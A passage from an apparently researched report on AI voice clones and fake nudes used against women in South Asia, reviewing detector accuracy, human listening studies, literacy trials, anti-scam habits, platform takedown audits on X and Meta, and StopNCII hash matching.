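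Helplines have a less extreme version of the problem. At Meri Trustline, roughly one case in ten involves AI. If 10 of every 100 pictures sent to a helpline are AI-made, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag nine AI-made pictures and nine real ones, so half of its warnings would be wrong.

The helpline could choose a more cautious detector instead. Judging by the figures in Chandra and colleagues' study, the best commercial image detector wrongly flagged about 1% of real pictures. Among the helpline's 100 pictures, it would flag about seven fakes and one real picture, so a warning would usually be right. It would also pass three fakes as real, and each of those could show a woman who has told the counsellor that she never posed for it.

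### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit

People can also ask experts to examine a file. The best-known public service for this in South Asia is India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a WhatsApp tipline run by the Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of fact-checkers, media companies and technology organisations. It opened to the public on 25 March 2024, a few weeks before the general election, in collaboration with WhatsApp's owner, Meta. Anybody can forward a voice note or video to the tipline, and Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) says the unit will assess whether AI made all or part of it. TimesTech's *MCA’s WhatsApp tipline has emerged as trusted resource to combat AI-generated misinformation* adds that users get a report back and that seven detection and forensics organisations help with the analysis.

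People with little schooling may already forward voice notes every day, so the WhatsApp tipline for deepfakes is easier to use than a web form. According to Eastern Mirror's *MCA, Meta partner to launch WhatsApp tipline to detect deepfakes in India* (2024), it offers support in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. A woman who speaks only Bengali, Marathi or Assamese would need help to use it, and she may not want to show the file to a helper.

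The unit said at its launch that it would deal specifically with audio and video. Undressing tools mostly produce still pictures, so the most common kind of fake nude would fall outside its work. Its purpose also suits public material better than private material. World Economic Forum (2024) describes it as a resource against misinformation in an election year, and it publishes assessments on an open WhatsApp channel. This helps a politician who wants a public correction, but a student in Dhaka or Dibrugarh may want as few people as possible to know that the video exists.

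The other limit is speed. TimesTech's instructions to users give no deadline for the promised report. Even an answer within hours would have come too late for the play-school owner in Indore.

Other South Asian countries have less capacity to detect fakes. Gamage and colleagues report that Sri Lanka's computer emergency team has confirmed high-profile fakes, including a video of the president endorsing an investment scheme, but lacks the resources to do more than react. They also note that most detection resources aren't available in Bengali.

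Experts have a big advantage over software because they can look for the original. The source videos that Dismislab found in Bangladesh are proof that a relative or police officer can understand without knowing what an equal error rate is. Many victims of undressing tools could find the original without an expert, because it is their own photograph. If a fake nude has the same face, tilt of the head and wedding decorations as a picture on the victim's Instagram account, putting the two side by side is better evidence than a detector's score. This doesn't work for a cloned voice or for a picture that AI made from a written description.

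### What a verdict is for

How accurate a detector needs to be depends on what somebody will do with the answer.

A platform that bans sharing intimate pictures without consent can remove one without knowing whether AI made it. It can find further copies by hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints and doesn't require judging whether AI was used. A detector's verdict could help more with a clothed picture, such as a fabricated hug, which breaks no rule on nudity. Mistaken removals also do little harm, since the platform can restore the picture.

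**Police evidence.** A score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that a recording is fake, and a defence lawyer could fairly ask how often the detector is wrong on similar files. None of the tests above provides that error rate for a Punjabi voice note that several relatives have forwarded. A score also doesn't identify who made the file. In the Babydoll Archi case, police found a suspect through Meta's records, not a detector. A detector may still be useful early on, if its result persuades an officer that the woman didn't pose for the picture and that her complaint is worth registering.

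Chayn's interviews suggest that proof an image is fake reassures a family only if it comes early and the relatives are open to it. A signed report from a familiar organisation might persuade a hesitant father, but a percentage from an app is much less likely to, especially if a cousin can run the picture through another app and get a different percentage.

To stop a payment, a detector must give an answer within seconds, but the most accurate systems need a lot of computing power. The best model from Girish and colleagues takes about eight seconds per clip on a chip built for data centres. Owais and colleagues found that lighter models need only a few thousandths of a second on a much smaller chip, but these did worse when training data was scarce and were more affected by noise and changes of pitch. Because WhatsApp encrypts calls, a detector would have to run on the victim's own phone,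 and a woman using an old shared handset is the least likely to have a phone that can run it. A bank can't hear the call, but it can see when a customer makes her first large payment to an unknown account, and it can delay that payment without judging whether the voice is real.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Deepfakes also help people deny genuine evidence by claiming it is fake. Indian politicians reportedly do this, and an abusive husband or a police officer filmed refusing a complaint could do the same. Gamage and colleagues, citing work by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, call the benefit to politicians the "liar's dividend". How often people in South Asia make such claims, and how often others believe them, is unknown.

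Detectors could make the excuse that a real recording is fake more convincing. The Bengali detector described above would have about a one in three chance of flagging a woman's genuine recording of her husband's threats as AI. Better detectors have much lower false-alarm rates, but the husband can try several. If five detectors each wrongly flag 5% of real recordings, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags hers is 23%. He can then show the judge, or her brothers, only that result. A court that accepts detector results should therefore ask which other detectors each side tried. The woman's best protection is the original file on the phone that recorded it, along with any messages that confirm what he said.

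A "not AI" verdict carries a different risk, because people are likely to take it to mean "real". The verdict may be wrong, as it would have been for most of the partly edited pictures that Sightengine checked. Even a correct verdict may mislead. A perfect detector would have found no AI in the pictures that Mahnoor's husband pasted together by hand, and he could have shown her father the result as evidence that they were real.

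A detector's verdict does the most harm when the picture is genuine. A reliable detector would have taken away the defence that worked for the house helper in Lahore, that the pictures were fake, and shown only that she had trusted her former partner. He wronged her by sharing the pictures without her consent, whether they were real or fake.

Helplines can reduce this risk by reporting only "signs of AI" or "no finding", never "real", and by letting the woman decide whether to run a test. She loses that choice once her husband can install the same detector on his phone.

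## Experiments on people: spotting fakes, training and warnings

Most people who get a suspicious voice note or picture have no detector, so they rely on their ears and eyes. In large listening experiments, people recognise roughly 60–70% of AI voices, when guessing would give 50%, and wrongly doubt about a third of real ones. Short lessons on spotting falsehoods have mostly failed with rural or less educated people in South Asia, but a course of several classes in Bihar, India, worked, and its effects lasted for months. Habits such as ringing a relative back look more promising against voice scams, because they work even if the clone is perfect.

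### Recognising a cloned voice

A scammer needs the listener to believe that the voice is her brother's, which is different from believing that it is human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with a cheap commercial service, using only each speaker's answers to two prompts. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without mentioning AI, and asked whether the same person spoke in both.

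| Pair of clips | How often the typical listener answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| One person, two real recordings | 100% |
| One person, a real recording and a clone | 83% |
| Two people with similar voices, both real | 11% |

The bottom row is a rough stand-in for an impostor who happens to sound like the relative. By that comparison, cloning raises the chance of passing from about one in nine to five in six. A gifted mimic would pass more than 11% of the time, and a sister who has heard her brother's voice for thirty years should be better at spotting a fake than strangers listening to clips of about five seconds.

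Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. Longer clips helped a little, and the listener's age and sex made no detectable difference.

The largest experiment of this kind is an online game described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Its 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements on English clips from 138 speech systems and caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% caught in a similar 2021 game. Commercial services, which an amateur is likely to use, made the most convincing fakes, and players caught only 61.3% of those. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% in the 2021 game to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings, but part of the fall could come from the recordings themselves, because some of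 the real speech in the newer game came from collections that did not exist in 2021.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, a team led from Lahore (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) played 22 Americans the openings of 16 scam calls, half of them AI-made and half read by people. The listeners labelled 37.5% correctly, but "unsure" counted as a wrong answer, so the score can't be compared directly with guessing. A separate analysis that allows for guessing habits found almost no ability to tell the two apart. Listeners treated "um", pauses and emotion as signs of a human, but the researchers had written the hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of speaker. The voices were generic American men, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would mistake a cloned voice for a relative's.

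There is less evidence on familiar voices. In *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, an online survey from 2021, 102 people heard clips of a professor, some cloned, and identified 37% of the fakes. The largest group, most of whom did not know the professor's voice, identified 27%. Two smaller groups identified 55% and 63%, which may mean familiarity helps, but a group of 17 also identified only 27%. Cloning has improved a lot since then.

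None of these experiments used a South Asian language. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier listening studies. Only two of them compared languages, and those covered English, German and Mandarin. People could be better or worse at spotting fakes in Punjabi or Sylheti. A tool trained mostly on English may reproduce a regional accent badly, which a relative would notice at once. But someone used to poor phone lines might blame an odd sound on the connection.

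### Recognising a synthetic picture

How well people spot AI-made pictures depends heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. In Kim and Kim (2026), *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 sorted portraits into real and AI-made and got 85.2% right. The AI portraits came from two popular generators used to recreate real photographs. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, picked difficult cases, and 165 people got 54% right.

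Accuracy also varies with the viewer's age, sex and device. Kim and Kim found that it fell by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age on phones, compared with 0.2 on computers. Among phone users, women in their fifties scored nearly 8 points below men of the same age, and women in their sixties 16 points below. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports accuracy of 88.5% for people in their twenties and 71.8% for those in their fifties. Kim and Kim recruited through online communities and social media, so an older woman in a village who uses her son's phone would probably score lower than their participants.

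These tests used wholly synthetic portraits. A fake nude usually keeps the woman's real face, so the scores are a poor guide to whether viewers would spot one. An NGO worker who has travelled across Bangladesh said in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) that many viewers also don't know such pictures can exist. Another participant said she couldn't tell whether the upsetting images she saw were edited, knew of no tool that would check them, and didn't always have "the head space" to try.

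### What a laboratory leaves out

People in experiments usually know that some of the clips are fake, can often replay them, and lose nothing by being wrong. A woman who hears her brother crying on the phone is thinking about the hospital rather than whether the voice is real. Falvey and Hackwood's Indian respondents named urgency most often among the triggers that scammers use (40%), followed by secrecy (33%). Urgency leaves the target less time to think, and secrecy keeps her from talking to someone who might have told her that the story sounded wrong.

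Gohsen and colleagues found some evidence that mild distraction doesn't make people much worse at spotting cloned voices. They asked 30 people to judge cloned newsreaders' voices while doing an easy memory task, and accuracy didn't generally fall. People did better when the researchers showed related news footage alongside the voice. But a memory task is nothing like fear, so accuracy could still fall during a frightening call, and an experiment with 30 people could easily miss a moderate drop.

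On a real call, the listener can also ask a question and hear how the caller answers, which she cannot do with a laboratory clip. With a voice note, she can only reply and wait for an answer.

Greater suspicion also has drawbacks. If one in ten calls from a "relative in trouble" used a clone, as in the earlier detector example, a listener as accurate as Müller and Choong's players would do much worse than the software. Out of 100 such calls, she would correctly suspect seven clones and wrongly suspect 32 real relatives. Only 18% of her suspicions would be right, and she would still believe three clones. A campaign that only tells people to distrust voices would probably lead them to suspect even more real relatives. It would be better to tell people that they can't determine by ear whether a voice is cloned.

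### Can people learn to do better?

The evidence on training people to spot fake voices is discouraging. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief practice changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make their answers more accurate. Nine of the 22 people in the Lahore team's study had taken part in cybersecurity awareness programmes, and they got 9.6 clips out of 16 wrong on average, compared with 10 for the whole group. Müller and Choong's players, who were shown the right answer each time, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, though some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up.

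Training works better for pictures, at least briefly. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 American adults to one of five kinds of lesson or to none. People with no lesson spotted 61.3% of fake images. Written tips about common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, raised this to 68.8%, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74.3%. A game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference. Two weeks later, none of the trained groups did significantly better than the people who had no lesson.

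The illustrated tips may also have made people doubt real photographs. People who saw the tips judged 80% of real photographs correctly, compared with 84% for people who had no lesson, and Geissler and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out a meaningful drop in accuracy. The tips also teach people to look for mistakes made by particular generators, and newer generators make those mistakes less often.

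### Literacy trials in India and Pakistan

Researchers in South Asia have run several randomised trials of media literacy, testing whether people can tell true news from false. The trials didn't include fake voices or nudes, but they reached people whom online experiments miss.

In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) showed people a short list of tips for spotting false news, modelled on a campaign run in 14 countries. Among highly educated Indians online, the tips widened the gap in perceived accuracy between true and false headlines by 17.5%. They also reduced belief in true headlines, though by less than in false ones. The study found no effect when interviewers gave the tips face to face to a largely rural Indian sample.

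Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested a more intensive intervention during the 2019 Indian election. The trial had 1,224 participants in Bihar, some of whom received an hour of in-person training that included demonstrations of two ways to verify a claim. On average, those who received the training were no better at identifying false stories afterwards.

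In a 2023 trial in urban Pakistan, Ali and Qazi compared a three-minute video about false news with the same video followed by personal feedback on how each viewer had dealt with false stories before. The video alone had no significant effect. The video with feedback improved people's ability to identify false news by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

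The best result came from a much longer course. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) worked with a Bihar government agency to run an experiment with about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. Pupils in some villages took four 90-minute classes on health misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework, while pupils in the others took classes in conversational English.

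| Trial | Participants | Training | Effect on telling true from false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Educated Indians online | Written tips | 17.5% improvement |
| Guess and colleagues | Largely rural Indians | Tips, face to face | None found |
| Badrinathan | Adults in Bihar | One hour in person | None found |
| Ali and Qazi | Adults in urban Pakistan | Three-minute video | None found |
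| Ali and Qazi | Adults in urban Pakistan | Video and personal feedback | 0.14 standard deviations |
| Amar and colleagues | Pupils in rural Bihar | Four classes over 14 weeks | 0.32 standard deviations |

An effect of 0.32 standard deviations would move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. When the researchers questioned 2,059 of the pupils again four months later, most of the effect remained (0.26). The pupils had also become better at judging political news, which the classes hadn't covered (0.31), and their parents had improved too. Only one in ten pupils owned a phone.

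Amar and colleagues attribute the success to repetition, a trusted instructor and a format that suited the setting. These explanations are plausible, but their trial also differed from the earlier ones in the participants' age, the subject and the state government's involvement, so we can't tell from it which differences mattered. Game-like training probably isn't a quicker way to get the same result. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that a popular online game helped people tell true Indian headlines from false ones.

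The classes increased boys' willingness to make a personal sacrifice to counter misinformation but didn't have this effect on girls, which should worry anyone planning such a course for girls. Amar and colleagues suggest that conservative gender norms stood in the way. Such norms may keep a girl from contradicting an uncle even when she knows a rumour is false.

Gamage and colleagues cite Guess and colleagues as evidence that even brief lessons work in South Asia, but the study supports this only for its educated online sample. Gamage and colleagues have better support for their point that existing programmes are mostly urban, in English and dependent on a device, and so tend to miss rural women, older people and those with little schooling.

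### From headlines to scams and fake nudes

The form of the Bihar course would probably suit lessons on scams. It needed no phones, pupils passed some of what they learned to their parents, and the skill of checking a source carried over from health to politics. Video could reach women who are no longer at school. According to *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026), women make up 58% of the people in rural India who go online on a shared device, and 62% of the low-literacy suburban women in the study watch YouTube every day. The paper reports that culturally adapted videos produced a lasting fall in belief in health myths. Ali and Qazi's result suggests that a generic video would do much less.

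It's unclear whether skill at judging headlines would carry over to scam calls. A pupil can think about a headline for as long as she likes and loses nothing if she is wrong, while someone on a scam call has to interrupt a person she believes is a frightened relative. Teaching people to check a source may help them do that, but a quiz about headlines can't test whether it does. A trial would have to measure whether they rang back or sent money.

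To reduce the harm from fake nudes, lessons would have to change how people other than the victim behave. Some of the lessons Geissler and colleagues tested made people less willing to share images they had recognised as fake, but this effect too disappeared within two weeks. The study mostly used everyday scenes, portraits and news-like pictures. A classmate who forwards a fake nude may know that it is fake and not care, and some of the families Chayn described would feel disgraced even if they knew it was fake. Teaching boys and parents not to forward these images or blame the victim would address the harm more directly than teaching them to spot errors in pictures.

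### Habits and warnings

Several proposed defences against voice scams don't depend on judging the voice. The listening and literacy studies above didn't test them, so the argument for most of them is based on how the scams work.

| Measure | Evidence | On a shared or basic phone |
|---|---|---|
| Family code word | Reasoning only | Works |
| Calling back | Self-reported habit | Works, if she knows the number |
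| Alert during the call | One simulated call | Mostly doesn't work |
| Label on incoming calls | Reasoning only | Needs reading, unless spoken |
| Delay on payments | Reasoning only | Works, through the bank |
| AI label on a picture | Indirect | Needs reading |

A family can agree on a code word that a relative must say when asking for money. This costs nothing, works on any phone and protects against human mimics as well as voice clones. But people have to remember the word in a panic, and a scammer can avoid it by posing as a doctor or policeman who has the relative's phone. The family also has to share a code word with everyone whose voice might be used. The play-school owner in Indore hadn't spoken to her cousin for two years, so they probably wouldn't have had one. A code word also doesn't protect a woman from an offender in her own family who knows it.

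**Calling back.** Ringing the cousin on a known number would have exposed the Indore caller, if the cousin had answered. Falvey and Hackwood report that many Indians who had been scammed switched to calling back on official numbers, but they don't say how many, and official numbers are for organisations such as banks, not relatives. The call needs to be an ordinary phone call, because a WhatsApp call will reach the thief if someone has taken over the relative's account. If the relative doesn't answer, a woman can ring someone who lives with him. She may not have these numbers on a borrowed phone, so a paper list would help.

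*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over, who often relied on trusted people to detect scams. Asking for help may be harder for a woman whose in-laws already object to her using a phone, because she would have to admit that a stranger had called.

The best direct evidence on alerts during a call comes from *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Korea's national police. In the experiment, 98 people listened to a scripted call from a fake prosecutor and rated their suspicion at five stages. Some got no alert, some got a single warning when the caller asked about their finances, and some got a running prediction of what the caller would say next. At the last stage, average suspicion was 4.4 without alerts, 5.6 with the single warning and 5.7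 with the predictions. The differences in the first three stages were not significant.

The simple warning did nearly as well as the elaborate one, which is encouraging for anyone building a low-cost tool. However, the researchers had told all participants that the caller might be a scammer, and they measured suspicion, not whether people would pay. Their system analyses the caller's words, not the voice, so a cloned voice wouldn't fool it. But a brother really calling from hospital and a scammer imitating him would say much the same things, so the alert would go off for both. The system would also need either a capable smartphone or a phone company that listens to the call.

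**Caller labels.** Some networks and apps show a registered name or a spam warning when a call comes in. A woman who can't read needs a spoken version, and a label from the phone network won't appear on a WhatsApp call. Offenders can use a SIM card registered to someone else, so a reassuring name may do harm.

A bank can hold the first large payment to a new recipient for an hour or so. In Indore the whole call took five minutes, so even a short delay would have given the family time to reach the cousin, and preventing a transfer is easier than recovering it. The daughter made four transfers averaging about ₹24,000, and a rule that looked at each payment separately might have let them all through. Banks should therefore add up payments to new recipients made within a short period. The delay would also hold up payments in real emergencies, though a hospital's account could be exempt.

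Falvey and Hackwood recommend showing the recipient's name before money moves. This might have made things worse in Indore, because one of the payment codes carried the name of a real doctor at the hospital. They also found that 47% of their respondents approved of companies using limited phone network data to stop fraud, and another 34% approved if companies did so only for suspicious payments. People who approve of these checks may still not accept a delay to their payments.

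A payment delay doesn't depend on the woman's phone, so it is the best of these measures for someone with an old handset. But if she uses her husband's account, the bank's message will go to him, which may stop the scam or start an argument about why she was sending money.

**AI labels on pictures.** Geissler and colleagues warn that labelling an image as AI-made may not remove its persuasive effect. They cite research in which AI-written text, false news and manipulated photographs still persuaded people after being labelled. A label could still help a woman when it rebuts an accusation based on the image, but only if the viewer can read it.

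### Who has to do the work

Critics of training object that it makes women responsible for preventing crimes against them. Lakshané's warning that training can backfire on victims is a version of this objection. The experiments strengthen it, because if listeners accept a clone as the same person about 80% of the time, it is unfair to tell a victim that she should have noticed.

Supporters of training can reply that women need useful habits now, because scammers are already calling and banks and platforms change slowly. This is a good argument for teaching people to call back, which takes two minutes and doesn't require cleverness, but a poor one for teaching them to listen for odd breathing.

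That reply is much weaker for fake nudes. The usual advice, to keep photographs private, places a heavy burden on women and gives them little protection. The people who make, forward and judge the pictures are the ones with something to learn, and a school course could reach many of them while they are young.

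## Tests of platform reporting and removal

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online usually wants it taken down before she wants anyone punished, and the platform can remove it fastest. In the best test of whether platforms respond, conducted on X in 2024, researchers reported 50 AI-made nudes. X removed all 25 that they reported as copyright violations within about a day, but none of the 25 that they reported as non-consensual nudity. A US law has since given platforms 48 hours to act on reports of non-consensual nudity, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do, or how they treat reports from South Asia.

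### What happens after a report

A woman reporting an image first has to find the right form. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett) examined the reporting screens of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. Most of the platforms require an account to report from inside the app, but all seven have at least one way to report without an account. Inside the app, she usually has to pick a single category. The one on Snapchat is "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which suggests a real picture. Facebook and Instagram list the option under bullying or adult content.

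Software then selects which reports a person will see. According to the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), Meta's system automatically closed a report if the software did not rate a violation as highly likely and nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours. Only reports of child sexual abuse were exempt. (Meta set up the Board to review its decisions about individual posts.) The woman could appeal, but Meta could close the appeal the same way.

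None of the seven platforms gave a clear deadline or a way to ask questions while waiting. TikTok and X hide a reported post from the person who reported it but not from anyone else, so she may well think it has been removed. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which over half of the people who had reported intimate image abuse got no response.

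Helplines can use the trusted-partner channels described earlier. Besides being faster, these channels help show that a woman did not consent, because Meta accepts a partner's word as evidence but not a friend's. Access is uneven. Google's help page refers people in Asia to DRF, but X's help page listed no support organisation, and the lawyer at the Bangladeshi workshop had no platform contact.

In May 2026, Indicator checked 16 services for *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* and found that all but Apple had some way to report a fake intimate image. It did not test whether anyone acts on the reports.

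### The audit on X

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested removal on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. To avoid harming anyone, they generated nude pictures of five women who did not exist, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to make sure that the faces matched no real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts. Posing as the women, they then reported the posts from five accounts as copyright violations and the posts from the other five as non-consensual nudity, keeping the messages as similar as the forms allowed. They watched each post for 21 days after reporting it.

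| | Copyright claim | Non-consensual nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average | Still up after 21 days |
| Accounts that X suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |
| Reporter must give a street address | Yes | No |
| Reporter must give official identification | No | Yes |

The copyright claims went to X under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to remove copied material promptly after a valid notice. At the time, no US federal law required platforms to remove non-consensual nudity, so X handled reports of it only under its own policy.

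The 25 removals amount to roughly five independent results, because X took down each woman's pictures as a batch, within minutes of each other. They are still strong evidence that X handled copyright and nudity reports differently. If X had treated the two alike and removed five of the ten batches, the chance of all five being copyright batches would be 1 in 252. The evidence that nudity reports never work is weaker, because five failed batches in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%.

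Li and colleagues attribute the gap between copyright and nudity reports to legal pressure. Another explanation is that a copyright claim is easier to decide. The reviewer gets a link to the original and a signed statement, while a reviewer handling a nudity report has to judge consent on a platform that allows consensual adult content. The test posts carried hashtags such as "#porn", which made them look like ordinary adult posts. The nudity form also asked for official identification, which a fictional woman cannot have, so a real woman with an identity card might have more success. The posts averaged eight views, and X might act faster on a picture that thousands of people have seen.

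Even the quick removals took 20 hours on average, compared with the two- and three-hour limits in India's current rules. Posts get most of their attention in roughly the first 30 hours, so by the time a woman reports a picture the day after it goes up, much of its audience has already seen it.

No repeat of the audit appears to have been published. Hindi (2026) calls the audit new research in a University of Michigan news article, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, but only because a conference accepted the paper for October 2026; the data are from 2024. Fontana and colleagues, who studied Grok's pictures on X in early 2026, still cite the audit as their evidence on removal.

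Their own data do set a rough upper limit on how much X was removing. When their software tried to fetch the pictures from 51,477 conversations, 1,436 were no longer available, probably because users had deleted them or X had taken them down. The researchers confirmed 1,526 abusive cases among the pictures that remained. Even if every missing picture had been abusive and X had removed them all, it would have removed under half of the abusive pictures. The real share was probably far lower, since users also delete harmless posts, although X may have removed more pictures later.

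Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove a real or AI-made intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid report and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. X has added a reporting option that names the act, but it is unclear whether X acts on such reports from Pakistan or Bangladesh. Researchers could find out by repeating the 2024 audit with some of the reports sent from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh.

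### Who can claim copyright

Tattle reports that copyright claims have often worked better for counsellors at the Indian helpline Meri Trustline than reporting the same material as gender-based abuse. This agrees with the audit and seems to cover more platforms than X, but Tattle gives no numbers. Counsellors can only use a copyright claim when the woman has a plausible right to the picture, so those cases may have been simpler to begin with.

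Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a woman can claim her selfies but not a picture her cousin took of her at a wedding. Jahan Ara, the Peshawar schoolgirl in Chayn's interviews, could not have claimed the picture somebody took of her without her knowledge. The photographer could, but he might be the one who leaked it. If AI made the picture from a written description, there may be no photograph to claim.

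Fake nudes made from a selfie are an intermediate case. The woman owns the selfie, and the fake copies her face and probably the background. But in the audit, the original and the posted picture were the same, so a reviewer could easily match them. A reviewer comparing a clothed selfie with a nude might reject the claim, and nobody has tested how often that happens.

The claim can also put her in danger. X sends a copy to the person who posted the picture, including the claimant's name, email address and street address. If that person is a violent husband she has left, he would learn where she lives. The law lets an agent file for the owner, so a lawyer or helpline could put their own address on the form. Help with the wording would also be useful, because when Li and colleagues tried a short message in a pilot, X asked for more information instead of removing the picture.

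In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the DMCA ineffective for intimate images because it was written to protect copyright holders. But because it is based on copyright, it also covers pictures that aren't nudes. If an ex-boyfriend posts a woman's own holiday selfie with an insulting caption, rules on nudity don't apply, but she owns the photograph and can demand its removal.

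### Two women on Instagram

In the 2024 case from India, an Instagram account that posted only AI-made pictures of Indian women shared a nude of a public figure, seen from behind with her face visible. A user reported it as pornography. Meta closed the report after 48 hours without reviewing it, then did the same when the user appealed. The user took the case to the Oversight Board, and Meta removed the picture only after the Board accepted it.

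The picture broke an obscure rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop" in the policy on bullying. The RATI Foundation, which runs Meri Trustline and regularly asks Meta to remove AI nudes, told the Board it had never heard of the rule. It had been reporting such pictures under other policies.

The Oversight Board made four recommendations:

- Move the rule into the policy on sexual exploitation, next to the one on non-consensual intimate images.
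- Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual".
- Replace "photoshop" with a term that covers AI.
- Treat signs that AI made or altered a sexual picture as evidence that the person shown did not consent.

Two years later, the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concluded that Meta had not meaningfully carried out these recommendations. Meta added AI-made pictures to its definition of non-consensual intimate imagery in October 2025 and counts the first recommendation as done. It was still working on a replacement for the term "photoshop" and did not expect to drop "derogatory". It still does not treat the use of AI as a sign that the person depicted did not consent. This is the Board's account, and Meta might describe its progress more favorably.

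The new case involved a woman who was not a public figure, and the countries listed for it are Colombia, Mexico and Peru. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress with her underwear briefly visible. Meta's software flagged the video the next day. Two users reported it and one appealed, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Oversight Board asked. Meta's specialists then left it up but restricted it to adults.

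Meta said it would have removed the video if the woman herself had reported it. Her friend made the appeal, and the woman had already closed her account, as had some of the survivors Chayn interviewed. Meta's form for reporting intimate images has a separate option for deepfakes, but when the Board examined it, only residents of Texas and Florida could use it, which excluded women living in South Asia.

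The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It also recommended letting users name trusted "connected accounts", such as a friend or relative, to report intimate images for them. This could be an improvement in Pakistan, where a brother or friend often makes the first call to a helpline. But a husband who controls his wife's phone could name himself. Meta objects that outsiders may make false claims about pictures that consenting adults chose to share. In families where cousins and in-laws already police women's accounts, relatives might well use this power against a woman's own posts. Notifying her of every report made in her name, and letting her cancel it, would reduce that risk if she alone can read her messages.

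Two cases can't show how often Meta fails, because the Board chooses cases that raise problems. But in both, Meta closed or ignored every ordinary report, and each picture came down only because a user took the case to the Board, which hears very few cases. DRF told the Board of Pakistani women in Italy and Britain who were targeted with such images and later became victims of honour killings. The Board doesn't say whether faster removal would have saved any of them.

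### Hash matching

Hash matching spares a woman from finding and reporting every copy. The best-known public service is StopNCII, which a British charity runs and anyone over 18 can use for free. It works in these steps:

1. The woman opens the website on the device that holds the picture and answers a few questions about it.
2. She selects the picture, and software on her device computes its hash, or digital fingerprint. One common method, PDQ, shrinks the picture to a small greyscale version and turns its broad pattern of light and dark into 256 ones and zeros. The picture itself never leaves the device.
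3. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies. According to Harlan and colleagues, these include Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X.
4. Each company computes hashes for pictures on its own service and counts how many of the 256 digits differ from the woman's. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 places. A company might treat 31 or fewer differences as a match.
5. The company checks the match against its own rules and removes the picture or blocks the upload.

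StopNCII's matching catches the same picture after resizing or compression, so it should work well on a file that people have forwarded many times. Cropping, mirroring or a thick border can prevent a match. A woman can also register a picture before anyone posts it. If a blackmailer sends her a fake nude as a threat, she can register it right away without telling the police or her family, but she can't if he has only described it.

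A newly generated picture gets past the system because the hash describes the whole image, not the person in it. If a classmate makes a fake nude of a woman and she registers it, he can run the same photograph through the same tool again and get a different body, perhaps in a different pose. The face is the same, but the pattern of light and dark has changed, and the two hashes may differ in a hundred places. Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka (2026), in *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence*, see this as a basic mismatch, because platforms built these systems for real pictures, which exist in only one original version. Registering the clothed photograph wouldn't help either, because a system loose enough to match it to the fakes would also block the ordinary photograph on her own profile.

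All the fakes of a woman show her face, so a platform could search for that instead. The Oversight Board considered letting users opt in to such a search but rejected the idea because facial recognition raises concerns about surveillance and bias. A woman from a conservative family who wants to keep her face off a platform might also not want to give it a face scan.

Meta uses the same technique internally, in what it calls Media Matching Service banks, and staff have to approve each addition. When the Board asked why the banks included a similar picture of an American celebrity but not the Indian picture, Meta said that news reports had alerted it to the American one. Pictures of private women rarely make the news, and Fontana and colleagues found that private individuals were nearly a quarter of the people in the abusive Grok pictures.

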